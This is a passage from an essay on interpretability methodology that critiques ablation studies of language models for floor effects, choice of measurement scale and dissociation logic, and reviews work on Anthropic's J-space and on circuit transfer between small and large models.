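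The parser also makes attempts to correct the model harder to evaluate. The best method tested added a direction to the residual stream, which corrected 19 of the 79 misses but turned 4 of the 65 detections into misses. Basu and colleagues argue that the parser's weakness doesn't bias this result, because it affects responses both with and without the added direction. But the parser would count a correction even if the added direction only changed the model's wording from "contact the patient's healthcare provider" to "call your doctor". The 39 misses that remain after better scoring would be a sounder test.

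### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a study of letter counting, provides better evidence of use errors. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and the models scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

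Linear probes could still read the count from the internal states at the end of the word, with over 80% accuracy at most layers. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. This fits a use error, in which the model has the information but loses some of it before answering.

The probes don't quite show that the models had counted. Datta and colleagues tested the probes on words that weren't in their training data, which rules out memorisation. But a model might represent only a word's spelling, and the probe could compute the count from that. Words with three i's also tend to be longer than words with one, so word length alone could help the probe. The researchers didn't run a control task, in which the same kind of probe learns arbitrary labels, to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

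Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to track how much more probability the model gave its wrong answer than the right one. The gap widened sharply in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the habitual answer by about 30 percentage points. They conclude that late components suppress the right count.

Part of this result follows from the choice of examples. The average was taken over questions the model got wrong, where the wrong answer must end up ahead, so the gap had to open at some layer. Because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, the gap would be expected to appear late. It would also widen without any suppression if "1" gained probability while the probability of the right count stayed the same. Activation patching gave some independent support for suppression, since copying in one late attention head's output from a prompt with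 the right count weakened Qwen2.5-3B's preference for that count.

An ablation could test the claim directly despite the low baseline. If removing the late components raised accuracy from 33% towards the probes' 80%, the models must have had the counts. The same pattern appeared in versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the researcher could repeat the test on those models.

### Long-tail questions

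Some explanations assume that a model has the relevant knowledge, but researchers sometimes test them on questions where it has none. One explanation for why language models pile up false statements is that a model produces a wrong word early and then has to make further claims that support it, even though it has the correct knowledge. Sadi and colleagues tested this with SimpleQA questions. They collected 111 answers, from three models, in which a wrong fact led to further claims. They then replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue.

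Replacing a wrong fact with the right one cut the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, but replacing it with a different wrong fact worked about as well. On the 97 answers that allowed a comparison, 45% had a later error after the right fact and 39% after the new wrong one (p = 0.38). The drop is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that missing knowledge caused the later errors. When asked for the fact by itself, the models got only 2 of 111 right.

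The models almost always lacked the correct facts, so the experiment couldn't show whether early mistakes prevent a model from giving correct answers it could otherwise give. It does show that the large improvement had some other cause, such as interrupting a chain of invented details. Sadi and colleagues draw the same conclusion and propose repeating the test using only questions that each model answers correctly in isolation.

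At a rate of 2 in 111, a researcher would need about 5,500 wrong answers from the same source to find 100 with a known fact. The rate is low partly because the sample contained only questions the models had answered wrongly. Easier questions would turn up known facts much faster. Model strength alone wouldn't have helped much, since one of the three models had 120 billion parameters.

One comparison in the same paper has a floor effect. Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B each answered 3 of 200 SimpleQA questions correctly, so replacing attention with another design appeared to make no difference to recall. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that, with scores this low, attention could still play a part.

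### Holding knowledge constant with invented worlds

Another approach is to ask about things that no model can have learned in training. *SYNTHWORLDS*, by Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), has two matching collections of more than 6,000 documents each. One describes real people and places, and the other has the same sentences and network of facts but with invented names and altered dates. The question "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" becomes "Who is the namesake of the city where Derek Veylan was born?" In both cases the model has to find the city and then the person it was named after.

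The difference in performance between the two worlds is the knowledge advantage gap,

KA = P(real) − P(invented).

Without the documents, a model's score in the invented world should be near the guess rate by design, so the gap between its real-world and invented-world scores measures what its stored knowledge contributes. Gu and colleagues found that models did better in both worlds with documents or a search tool, but a gap remained. Some of that gap may arise because unfamiliar names can be harder to keep track of than familiar ones, even when the text contains every fact needed.

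The invented world is useless for ablation studies without the documents, because the model's accuracy is already too low for an ablation to reduce it. With the documents, every question can be used if the model receives the right pages, so the researcher in the earlier example could use all 100 questions instead of 35. The invented names also remove shortcuts like the one from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris", though general knowledge still helps because, for example, a hospital with an invented name still has doctors.

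The price, as with any facts supplied in the prompt, is that the model reads them instead of recalling them.

A researcher interested in recall could fine-tune the model on the invented documents until it answers every single-fact question without them, then ask the chained questions. All the questions would again be eligible, and the facts would be in the parameters. But training on a fact in one direction often doesn't teach a model to answer the reverse question, so the documents would have to state each fact in the direction the chain needs. The fine-tuned model would also differ somewhat from the one the researcher set out to study, so the researcher would need to remeasure its ability to chain real facts.

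## Claims that an ablation harms one ability and spares another

A researcher who can tell missing facts from failures to chain them may want to make a stronger claim, that a component chains facts and has nothing to do with recalling them. The usual evidence comes from running one ablation on two tasks, A and B:

1. The ablation lowers the score on A.
2. It leaves the score on B alone.
3. If the component served B, the score on B would have fallen.

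When an ablation lowers a model's score on task A but not on task B, a researcher might conclude that the component serves A and not B. This assumes that B's score would have fallen if the ablation had harmed the ability B tests, which is false when B's score was already at its floor. Suppose A is a set of one-hop questions, such as "What is the capital of Finland?", and B is a set of two-hop questions. The ablation lowers one-hop accuracy from 60% to 40%, while two-hop accuracy stays at 1%. The researcher might conclude that the component recalls facts and plays no part in chaining them. But two-hop accuracy would have stayed near 1% even if the ablation had destroyed the model's ability to chain facts.

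If the model's score on ability A is already at its floor, the researcher can reach the opposite of the correct conclusion. Suppose a component chains facts and does nothing else, in a model that gets 1% of two-hop questions right. Removing it can lower two-hop accuracy by at most one point. If the removal also does slight general damage, one-hop accuracy might fall from 60% to 55%, and the component will appear to serve recall and not chaining. Huang's comparison of copying with arithmetic would have carried this risk if it had relied on accuracy, because GPT-2 small never got the arithmetic right.

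### How the choice of scale can reverse the conclusion

Most cases are less extreme. Suppose an ablation lowers two-hop accuracy from 12% to 5% and one-hop accuracy from 60% to 50%, and guessing would score 0% on both. Which ability it harmed more depends on how the researcher measures the loss. One measure in the table is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The last column shows what two-hop accuracy would have been after the ablation if it had lost as much as one-hop accuracy did on each scale.

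| Scale | Two-hop loss | One-hop loss | Two-hop accuracy after an equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 7 | 10 | 2% |
| Share of correct answers | 58% | 17% | 10% |
| Log-odds | 0.95 | 0.41 | 8.3% |

In points, the ablation harmed one-hop questions more. On the other two scales, it harmed two-hop questions more.

Each scale fits a different assumption about what the component does. Measuring the drop in percentage points makes sense if the model has several separate routes to an answer and the component handles some questions that no other route can. The drop is then the share of such questions, which is 7% for two-hop questions and 10% for one-hop questions.

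Measuring harm by the share of correct answers lost makes sense if every correct answer depends on the component and the ablation makes the component fail at a fixed rate. A strong ability and a weak one then lose the same share. The headroom formula relies on this assumption, so the researcher should first subtract any guess rate.

Log-odds make sense if the model favours the right answer to some degree on each question, and the ablation reduces that preference by about the same amount on every question. Narrowly correct answers change first, so the same reduction lowers accuracy by many points when accuracy is near 50% and by few when it is near 0% or 100%.

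A further complication is that each two-hop question requires two acts of recall. In the example, one-hop accuracy after the ablation is 50/60, or 83%, of what it was. If the ablation reduces the success rate of each recall in a two-hop question by the same factor, both succeed 0.83² = 69% as often as before, and two-hop accuracy falls from 12% to 8.3% without any harm to chaining. (The log-odds row gives the same figure by coincidence.) Only the remaining fall, from 8.3% to 5%, would be evidence about chaining, and on 100 questions that is a difference of about three answers.

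A researcher rarely knows which assumption is right. It helps to choose the scale before running the ablation and to report all four accuracies so that readers can calculate the results on other scales.

### Dissociations in psychology

When a treatment's effect differs between two tasks, statisticians call the difference an interaction. In 1978, the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus pointed out that many interactions disappear if researchers stretch or squeeze parts of the measurement scale. The example above is one of these, since some scale makes the fall from 12% to 5% as large as the fall from 60% to 50%. In 2012, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues surveyed psychologists, textbooks and published articles, and found that most experimental psychologists were still unaware of the issue.

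Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps the scores in order. If both tasks start at 60% and an ablation lowers one to 50% and the other to 20%, the second drop is larger on any such scale because it includes the whole of the first. This is a strong reason to compare tasks with equal baselines, though the comparison still assumes that a given accuracy reflects the same level of ability on both tasks.

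Neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain injury, had a related worry about task difficulty. After brain surgery, a patient known as H.M. could repeat a short list of digits but could hardly form lasting new memories. This is a single dissociation, in which damage harms one ability and spares another. It could mean that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain, or that forming lasting memories is harder, so any damage affects it first.

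A patient known as K.F. showed the opposite pattern to H.M., reliably repeating only about two digits but learning new material normally. Together the two cases form a double dissociation, which difficulty alone can't explain. If brain injuries differed only in severity, K.F.'s injury would have to be more severe than H.M.'s to explain his worse digit repetition, and less severe to explain his better learning. This argument uses only who scored higher on each test, so changing a test's scale doesn't affect it.

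Researchers can look for two ablations that each harm a different task and spare the other. One-hop and two-hop questions about the same facts are a poor pair of tasks for this, because an ablation that stops a model from recalling those facts will also make it fail the two-hop questions. A better pair would be two-hop questions about very familiar facts and one-hop questions about obscure ones.

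Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that a system has a separate module for each ability. In 1995, David Plaut reported that damage to a neural network trained to read could impair its reading of abstract words more than concrete words, or the reverse, although the network had no separate module for either.

### Ablating the J-space in Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argue that a model needs a small part of its activations, called the J-space, for flexible internal reasoning but not for most routine processing. The paper introduced the Jacobian lens, which supplies a direction for every token in the vocabulary. The J-space is the part of the residual stream that a sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's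 activations.

To test this, they removed the ten most active lens directions from the residual stream at each token position. They kept any direction for one of the ten tokens that the intact model was most likely to output next, because removing it could stop the model from giving an answer it had already computed. They did this over three different ranges of layers and called the three versions light, medium and heavy ablation. As a control, they removed random directions over the medium range.

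Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of 50 two-hop prompts correctly when intact, but heavy ablation brought its accuracy close to zero. The same ablation changed the model's predictions much less at most positions in ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues then ran 14 tasks, using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, without ablation, as a reference.

| Result for ablated Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| At or near the intact model's score, even under heavy ablation | MMLU, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
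| Well below intact Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-hop questions, translating, writing sonnets |

The ablation also harmed answers on a mathematics test much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replaced what the model would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space.

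Accuracy on the two-hop task started near its maximum, so the result doesn't have a floor problem. Difficulty is a more serious rival explanation, because the harmed tasks may be the ones that any damage would affect first. On those tasks, the ablated Sonnet does worse than intact Haiku. Wherever it also does better than Haiku on a spared task, the two models cross over in the same way as H.M. and K.F., and a difference in overall strength can't explain both results.

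The two groups of tasks also differ in format. In the spared tasks, the model picks its answer from the prompt or from a short list of labels, while in the harmed ones it has to produce its own answer. The ablation seriously harmed answers to trivia questions, which mostly require recall, but spared the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Yet Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space.

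One possible reason is that models look up facts before they need them. Neel Nanda gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", along with other facts such as "Chicago". The ablation spares only tokens that the model is likely to output at that same position, so it could delete "basketball" at "Jordan" and make the model fail a one-hop question without harming its reasoning. Repeating the trivia questions with four answer options would help show whether the failures come from the question format or from a loss of ability.

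The random control is also weaker than it seems. In a residual stream of 5,000 numbers, ten random directions carry about 0.2% of the squared length on average, probably far less than the most active directions carry. Removing them does less damage for that reason alone, unless the researcher scales up the control to match. Gurnee and colleagues did match the sizes in another experiment, on how models describe experience, and those controls had little effect.

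### Narrower tests on the same models

Some of the paper's smaller experiments make a better case for selectivity than the 14 tasks do. In one, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish or another language and then did one of several tasks that depend on knowing the language, all of which it did well at baseline. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced the language's lens direction with another's, such as Spanish with French. Across eight passages, the model nearly always named the new language when asked which language it was reading. Its answers to questions that used the language also changed. For example, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

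Low baselines and general damage can't easily explain the difference, because every task started near its ceiling and the swap produced specific wrong answers. But the swap was made only at the question's tokens. When the model continues the passage, it can draw directly on the Spanish text, so that task may have been spared because the swap didn't reach the information it used.

Another experiment comes close to a double dissociation. The model read a sentence that implied a concept without naming it. For example, croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower imply France. The model was then told to name either that country or a different one. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the "France" direction at one of two depths. Ablating it about 40% to 55% of the way through the model left naming almost unchanged but harmed avoidance, making the model about five times as likely to say "France" when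 it was supposed to avoid it. Ablating it about 75% to 90% of the way through made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction, which harmed naming and, if anything, helped avoidance. This reversal between the two depths would remain under any change of measurement scale.

They used only 63 items on which the model had done both tasks well, so we would expect some decline from regression to the mean. To check for this, they suppressed a different concept of the same kind by an equal amount. This affected avoidance significantly less.

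Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a further test as promising. The model sees sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words between them. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired the model's predictions of the last word when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. Longer gaps probably make the task harder for the intact model too, so the result is hard to interpret without the intact model's baseline at each gap length.

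In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations in these models have a privileged role in reasoning and report. They are less sure that these representations form a single workspace, since each might influence later processing through its own mechanism. Ablating ten directions at a time can't distinguish these possibilities, because it would disrupt many separate mechanisms as readily as a single shared mechanism.

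### Nanda's replication on an open model

Anthropic asked Nanda to review the paper and gave him an advance draft. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he repeated several of its experiments on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts instead of the original thousand, which should matter little because ten prompts worked almost as well in the paper's own tests.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
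|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model is about to report | Weak but positive effect |
| Dividing the layers into blocks by the similarity of their lens directions | Similar blocks, less clean |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Finding unstated concepts in multilingual prompts and prompts with typos | Replicated |
| Finding concepts that a prompt suggests by association | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success |
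| Swapping the bridge in two-hop questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Planning a rhyme, and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims hold. For the association prompts, he relied partly on his own judgement, because his test accepted only one correct concept per prompt and he found relevant concepts ranked highly when he read the examples. His replication supports the existence of something like a workspace. However, he doesn't list ablating the whole J-space among the experiments he repeated, so his replication doesn't test the claim that removing it spares routine tasks.

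Nanda's two-hop result shows why questions can be too easy as well as too hard. In Claude, swapping the bridge (the intermediate step) took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, as it should if the model works out the bridge first. In Qwen, swapping the answer was always at least as effective as swapping the bridge. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer weren't hard enough and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The model might represent something like "Frenchness", separately represent that the question is about a capital, and combine the two to get "Paris" without identifying France as a step. Swapping "France" for "China" would then change the answer even though the model hadn't chained two steps together.

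He advises researchers to write two-hop questions that their model can answer without written reasoning. His own result suggests that the questions must also be hard enough to need the bridge.

The failures on rhymes and arithmetic are harder to interpret. Nanda says they may be due to experimenter error or to Qwen's weaker abilities. The arithmetic failures could also come from tokenization. He notes that many models read each digit as a separate token, and in such a model the lens has no single direction for an intermediate result like 21. The model might then use 21 internally without the lens detecting it. Reporting Qwen's accuracy on the same problems before any intervention would show whether weak ability is a plausible explanation.

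### The same ablation in a model that starts near zero

Suppose a researcher runs the J-space ablation on a 4-billion-parameter model. Before the ablation, the model gets 2 of the 50 two-hop prompts right and scores 90% on sentiment. Afterward, it gets none right and scores 88%. Gurnee and colleagues present task scores as a share of the intact model's score. On that scale, two-hop reasoning falls to 0% of its baseline and sentiment stays at 98%. The chart would look much like the one for Sonnet 4.5, but the reasoning result would depend on two answers. If a changed answer were equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, two changed answers would go the same way half the time.

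If the model gets no two-hop prompts right before the ablation, the share of correct answers lost is undefined, and accuracy can't show whether the ablation harmed reasoning or spared it. The experiment could still show whether classification, grammar and ordinary text prediction survive the ablation, because a small model can have high baselines on those. A continuous measure might also reveal an effect on reasoning, but only if the intact model gives the right answers higher probability than plausible wrong ones.

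Letting the model write out its steps might raise its accuracy enough to give a usable baseline. But in Sonnet 4.5, written steps also made mathematics performance much less sensitive to the ablation, so the researcher would lose much of the effect under study.

A fairer test would compare the two-hop questions with one-hop questions that are equally hard for the model. If the model gets 12% of the two-hop questions right, the researcher can choose one-hop questions about facts obscure enough that it gets 12% of those right too. Suppose the ablation then lowers two-hop accuracy to 5% and one-hop accuracy to 11%. Because both started at 12%, the two-hop loss is larger on any scale. About 160 questions of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two losses, provided the ablation doesn't also change which questions the model gets right by luck.

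The ablation may be less selective in a smaller model. When Gurnee and colleagues used it to study how models describe experience, the larger Claude models wrote more flatly and mechanically but stayed coherent, while Haiku 4.5 became less coherent before its descriptions changed in any other way. A researcher who removes ten directions from a model of 4 billion parameters should therefore check first that the model can still write normally, and use fewer directions or layers if it can't.

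## When a mechanism found in a small model recurs in larger ones

Researchers who ablate a 4-billion-parameter model usually hope to learn about other models too. They are counting on transfer, which means that a finding about one model also holds in another they haven't studied. A finding can transfer in one sense but not in another. Suppose ablations show that head 6 in layer 4 of a small model copies names. A larger model has more layers and more heads per layer, so "head 6 in layer 4" doesn't identify a corresponding part. Even a second model of the same size, trained on the same text, may copy names with a different head, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily.

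The comparisons below mostly involve tasks that both the small and the large model can do. Some mechanisms may exist only above a certain model size, and these comparisons would miss them.

### What two models can have in common

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes, or ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond. For example, the mechanism might be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. After "Ana Ruiz called, and then Ana", it makes "Ruiz" more likely.

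| Axis | Example of a claim about two models |
|---|---|
| Function | Both have heads that do this |
| Position | The heads are about halfway through the layers in both |
| Development | The heads form in both after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relations | In both, the heads depend on an earlier head that attends to the previous token |
| Configuration | The heads' parameters have similar values, so they lie in the same region of "weight space" |

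Trott thinks function is probably the only one of the five that two circuits must share to count as the same.

Two models can compute the same function using different algorithms, or series of steps. One might add two numbers digit by digit while the other recalls memorised sums. To show that an algorithm transfers, a researcher has to find the same kinds of component in both models and show that these components pass the same information to each other in each model.

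Trott tested position and development on a very simple component, a head that attends to the immediately preceding token. He used nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs of each model differed only in their random seed. He scored each head by

R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n, n−1)] / (n − 1),

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head gives to token j when it processes token i. If a head gives the preceding token 90%, 80% and 70% of its attention in a four-token sentence, R is 0.8.

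In all four sizes, the highest-scoring head began to stand out after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. In larger models, the growth started slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak. The position of the strongest heads was much less regular. In the 14-million-parameter model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and across sizes they tended only somewhat towards the middle layers.

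The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly, even if one rises somewhat later. Most of Trott's 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, and each of those is about twice as far into training as the one before, so he can date the rise only to within a factor of about two. He also measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the test doesn't show whether the heads share a function.

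### The same steps with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did look at function and algorithm. They also used Pythia models, searching those with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for the circuits behind four tasks: completing the sentences about Mary and John, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and finishing a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. A circuit here is the smallest set of connections that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance when the researchers corrupt all the others.

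Low baselines weren't a problem, because Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that small models can learn. All the models except the smallest performed about equally well by the end of training. The smallest never learned the names task, so they excluded that model when they compared algorithms on the task.

The algorithm has three steps. Some heads detect a repeated name, inhibition heads then signal to avoid it, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Copy-suppression heads also lower the probability of the repeated name directly. For each step, Tigges and colleagues measured what share of the total effect came from heads of the expected kind. That share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

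This is good evidence that the main steps recur. The larger models may also do other things, since in some steps up to half of the effect came from heads that fit none of the expected types.

Much else varied:

- Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one after about 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and the model stayed as good at the task.
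- Larger models had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and circuit size ran from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.
- Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger models did. It relied on induction heads to detect the repetition.
- Copy-suppression heads helped the Pythia models choose the right name. In GPT-2 small, where Kevin Wang and colleagues first mapped this circuit in 2022, the same kind of head made the right name less likely.

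The heads involved in these tasks also formed after a similar amount of training in all the models, around 2 to 8 billion tokens. But every Pythia model trains on the same data, and Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn the most frequent tasks in their data first, so the timing might be quite different in a model family trained on other data. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms, in which case models of different sizes could solve them differently.

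Some differences between circuits come from the search rather than the models. Suppose a model has eight heads that copy names equally well, and any four of them are enough to keep 80% of its performance. A search for the smallest circuit that does this will stop at four heads. If two searches each pick four at random, they will share only two heads on average. A researcher comparing a small model's circuit with a larger model's could find just as little overlap even if both models used the same mechanism.

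It therefore makes sense to search each model several times, with different example sentences or a different search method, and see how much the resulting circuits differ. A difference between models is evidence about the effect of size only if it is clearly larger than the differences within each model. It's also better to compare what the heads do than which heads they are. If the small model's circuit has four name movers and the larger model's has four others, the mechanism may well be the same.

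### Predicting what a larger model does

A stricter test of transfer is to use a finding from one model to predict something new about another. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, did this with the names circuit from GPT-2 small. They first found the circuit again in GPT-2 medium, which is about three times the size. They then tested GPT-2 medium on a task it does badly, in which the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one of them. The model always named one of the three colors but was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three.

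The two tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important heads. The main difference was in the inhibition heads. On the names task they attend to the wrong name, but on the colors task they spread their attention over all three colors, including the correct one, which makes their signal useless. Merullo and colleagues predicted that the model would improve if these heads attended only to the two wrong colors. They forced three inhibition heads to do so, along with one "negative mover" head, which lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no answer that had been right became wrong.

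Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, and the negative mover suppresses any color it attends to. Changing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. More interestingly, changing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, largely by making the mover heads pay less attention to the wrong colors, as expected from the names circuit. So the connection between these two kinds of head carried over to a larger model and a new task, although the model couldn't use it well without intervention.

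The experiment also suggests a way around the floor, which is to repair what is broken instead of ablating a part that works. An ablation on this task could have lowered the score by only about 16 points, the model's headroom, while a repair could have raised it by 50. But a repair requires a good idea of what is broken, which here came from a task the model could already do.

The overlap between the two tasks was much harder to see in larger models. The ten most important heads for each task had five in common in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet of the ten that mattered most for names in GPT-2 XL, four also acted as movers on the color task and one as a negative mover. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more possible paths, so two tasks are less likely to use exactly the same one. This preliminary analysis covered only the last step of the circuits, but it's a good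 example of how comparing only the top heads can miss a function that two tasks share.

### Mapping a circuit from one model to another

In both of those studies, people had to work out what the heads did. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to automate the comparison. For Llama-3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, their method works like this:

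1. Score each of the small model's 528 components (attention heads and the blocks that process each position separately) by its importance for a task. These scores form a list, s.
2. Multiply s by a matrix W, which has 528 rows and 700 columns, to get a predicted score for each of the larger model's 700 components.
3. Convert each predicted score into a gate m between 0 and 1, and run the larger model with each component's output replaced by m × (normal output) + (1 − m) × (corrupted output). The corrupted output comes from an altered prompt.
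4. Adjust W until the larger model's predictions are close to normal while as many gates as possible stay nearly closed.

In the hardest test, W was trained on five tasks and applied to a sixth. The score was the area under a curve showing how much of the larger model's performance remained as a growing share of the top-ranked components was kept. This was compared with the score from a direct search of the larger model.

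The table gives the results for the multiple-choice questions about an object's color. An untrained W scores 0.25, or 0.28 in the last row. Shao and colleagues report recovery as the transferred score divided by the direct one, which includes points that an untrained W would also earn. The last column subtracts that baseline from both scores before dividing, as in the headroom correction.

| Models | Transferred | Direct | Reported recovery | Recovery above baseline |
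|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

(A score can exceed 1 because a circuit can do better alone than the full model does. The transferred scores are the best of several ways of training W.)

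Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer gets harder as the gap in size grows and as the models become less compatible. The table fits the claim about compatibility better than the claim about size. The transferred score from the 1-billion-parameter Llama was about the same for both larger models. Recovery was half as high on the 8-billion-parameter model as on the 3-billion-parameter one because the direct search scored 1.02 on the larger model and 0.47 on the smaller. Among the Qwen models, recovery was best across the widest size gap.

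The 103% therefore mostly reflects how badly the direct search did on the 3-billion-parameter Llama, where it scored between 0.25 and 0.28 on three of the six tasks, barely better than an untrained W. Shao and colleagues suggest that direct searches become less reliable as models grow, and that a small model may give a cleaner signal. This could explain the weak result at 3 billion parameters, but not the much stronger one at 8 billion.

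The method does carry over some information from the small model. On addition and subtraction, the transferred circuits for the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored about 0.5, while the direct search scored about 0.25. Shuffling the small model's scores before applying W made the result worse on all six tasks, though the size of the drop varied a lot. The score fell from 0.49 to 0.25 on subtraction but only from 0.47 to 0.40 on easy science questions, so most of the science score didn't depend on which of the small model's components were important.

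Training W also requires interventions inside the larger model. Once W is trained, researchers can avoid a full search for each new task, but they can't use it to study a model whose internal states they can't access.

### Attention design and circuit shape

An old small model and a new large one differ in more than size. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of the attention block predicts the shape of a circuit better than parameter count does.

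An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, then takes in a "value" from the tokens that match. Each head in Pythia models has its own keys and values, while groups of six or seven heads share one set in Qwen2.5 models. Venkatesh removed heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to do 80% of the possible damage.

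| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts known to the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(Pythia-160M can't do the repeated-sequence task, so its "more than 20" doesn't describe a circuit at all.)

Part of the contrast between the families comes from counting different units. Removing one shared set of keys and values in Qwen disables every head that uses it. Qwen2.5-1.5B has only 56 such sets, while Pythia-1.4B has 384 separate heads. Assuming each removal disabled a different set, the circuit for repeated sequences takes up 11% of the sets in Qwen and 6% of the heads in Pythia, so Qwen's is less concentrated. For facts, Qwen's circuit is more concentrated even as a percentage, taking up 2% of the sets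 compared with 13% of the heads in Pythia.

The count also depends heavily on the questions. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals on the 84 questions that all three Pythia models answered correctly, but only four on the full set of 357 that it answered correctly. Comparing model sizes without fixing the set of questions could therefore show almost any trend.

Within Qwen2.5, the main site of factual recall moved abruptly. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the most important head for facts was in layer 4, counting from 0. In the two larger models it was in layer 0. Removing all the attention heads in layer 0 cut accuracy on facts by 36% in the smallest model, 97% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 93% in the largest. All three models were tested on facts they knew, so a low baseline can't explain this. (Venkatesh also describes a change in concentration, but the paper gives two different counts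 for the smallest model, one and eight.)

It is less certain that layer 0 recalls facts. The damage could be general disruption, as with the early heads that Huang removed from GPT-2 small. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same head was most important for both facts and names, and in Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for the two tasks share one set of keys and values. This pattern looks more like a general bottleneck than a mechanism for facts. Venkatesh's control ablations did no such damage, but they were in other layers. A better control would check whether the models can still predict ordinary text after the same removal.

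Either way, a map of the 0.5-billion-parameter model would have been a poor guide to the larger ones, while a map of the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have worked well for one nearly five times its size. The study can't establish that attention design causes the difference between the families. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and Venkatesh used differently worded factual questions for each. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the cause would take two models that differ only in attention design.

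### The same rate with different cases

An effect may appear at the same rate in a small and a large model but not on the same questions. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) helps test this because it compares the same 50 cases between training runs and between model sizes.

Xun trained models from scratch on simulated worlds in which one quantity, X, affects another, Y. In the test worlds, a hidden factor makes high X go with low Y, although raising X raises Y. Similarly, when the sickest patients get the highest doses of a medicine, high doses go with poor health even if the medicine works.

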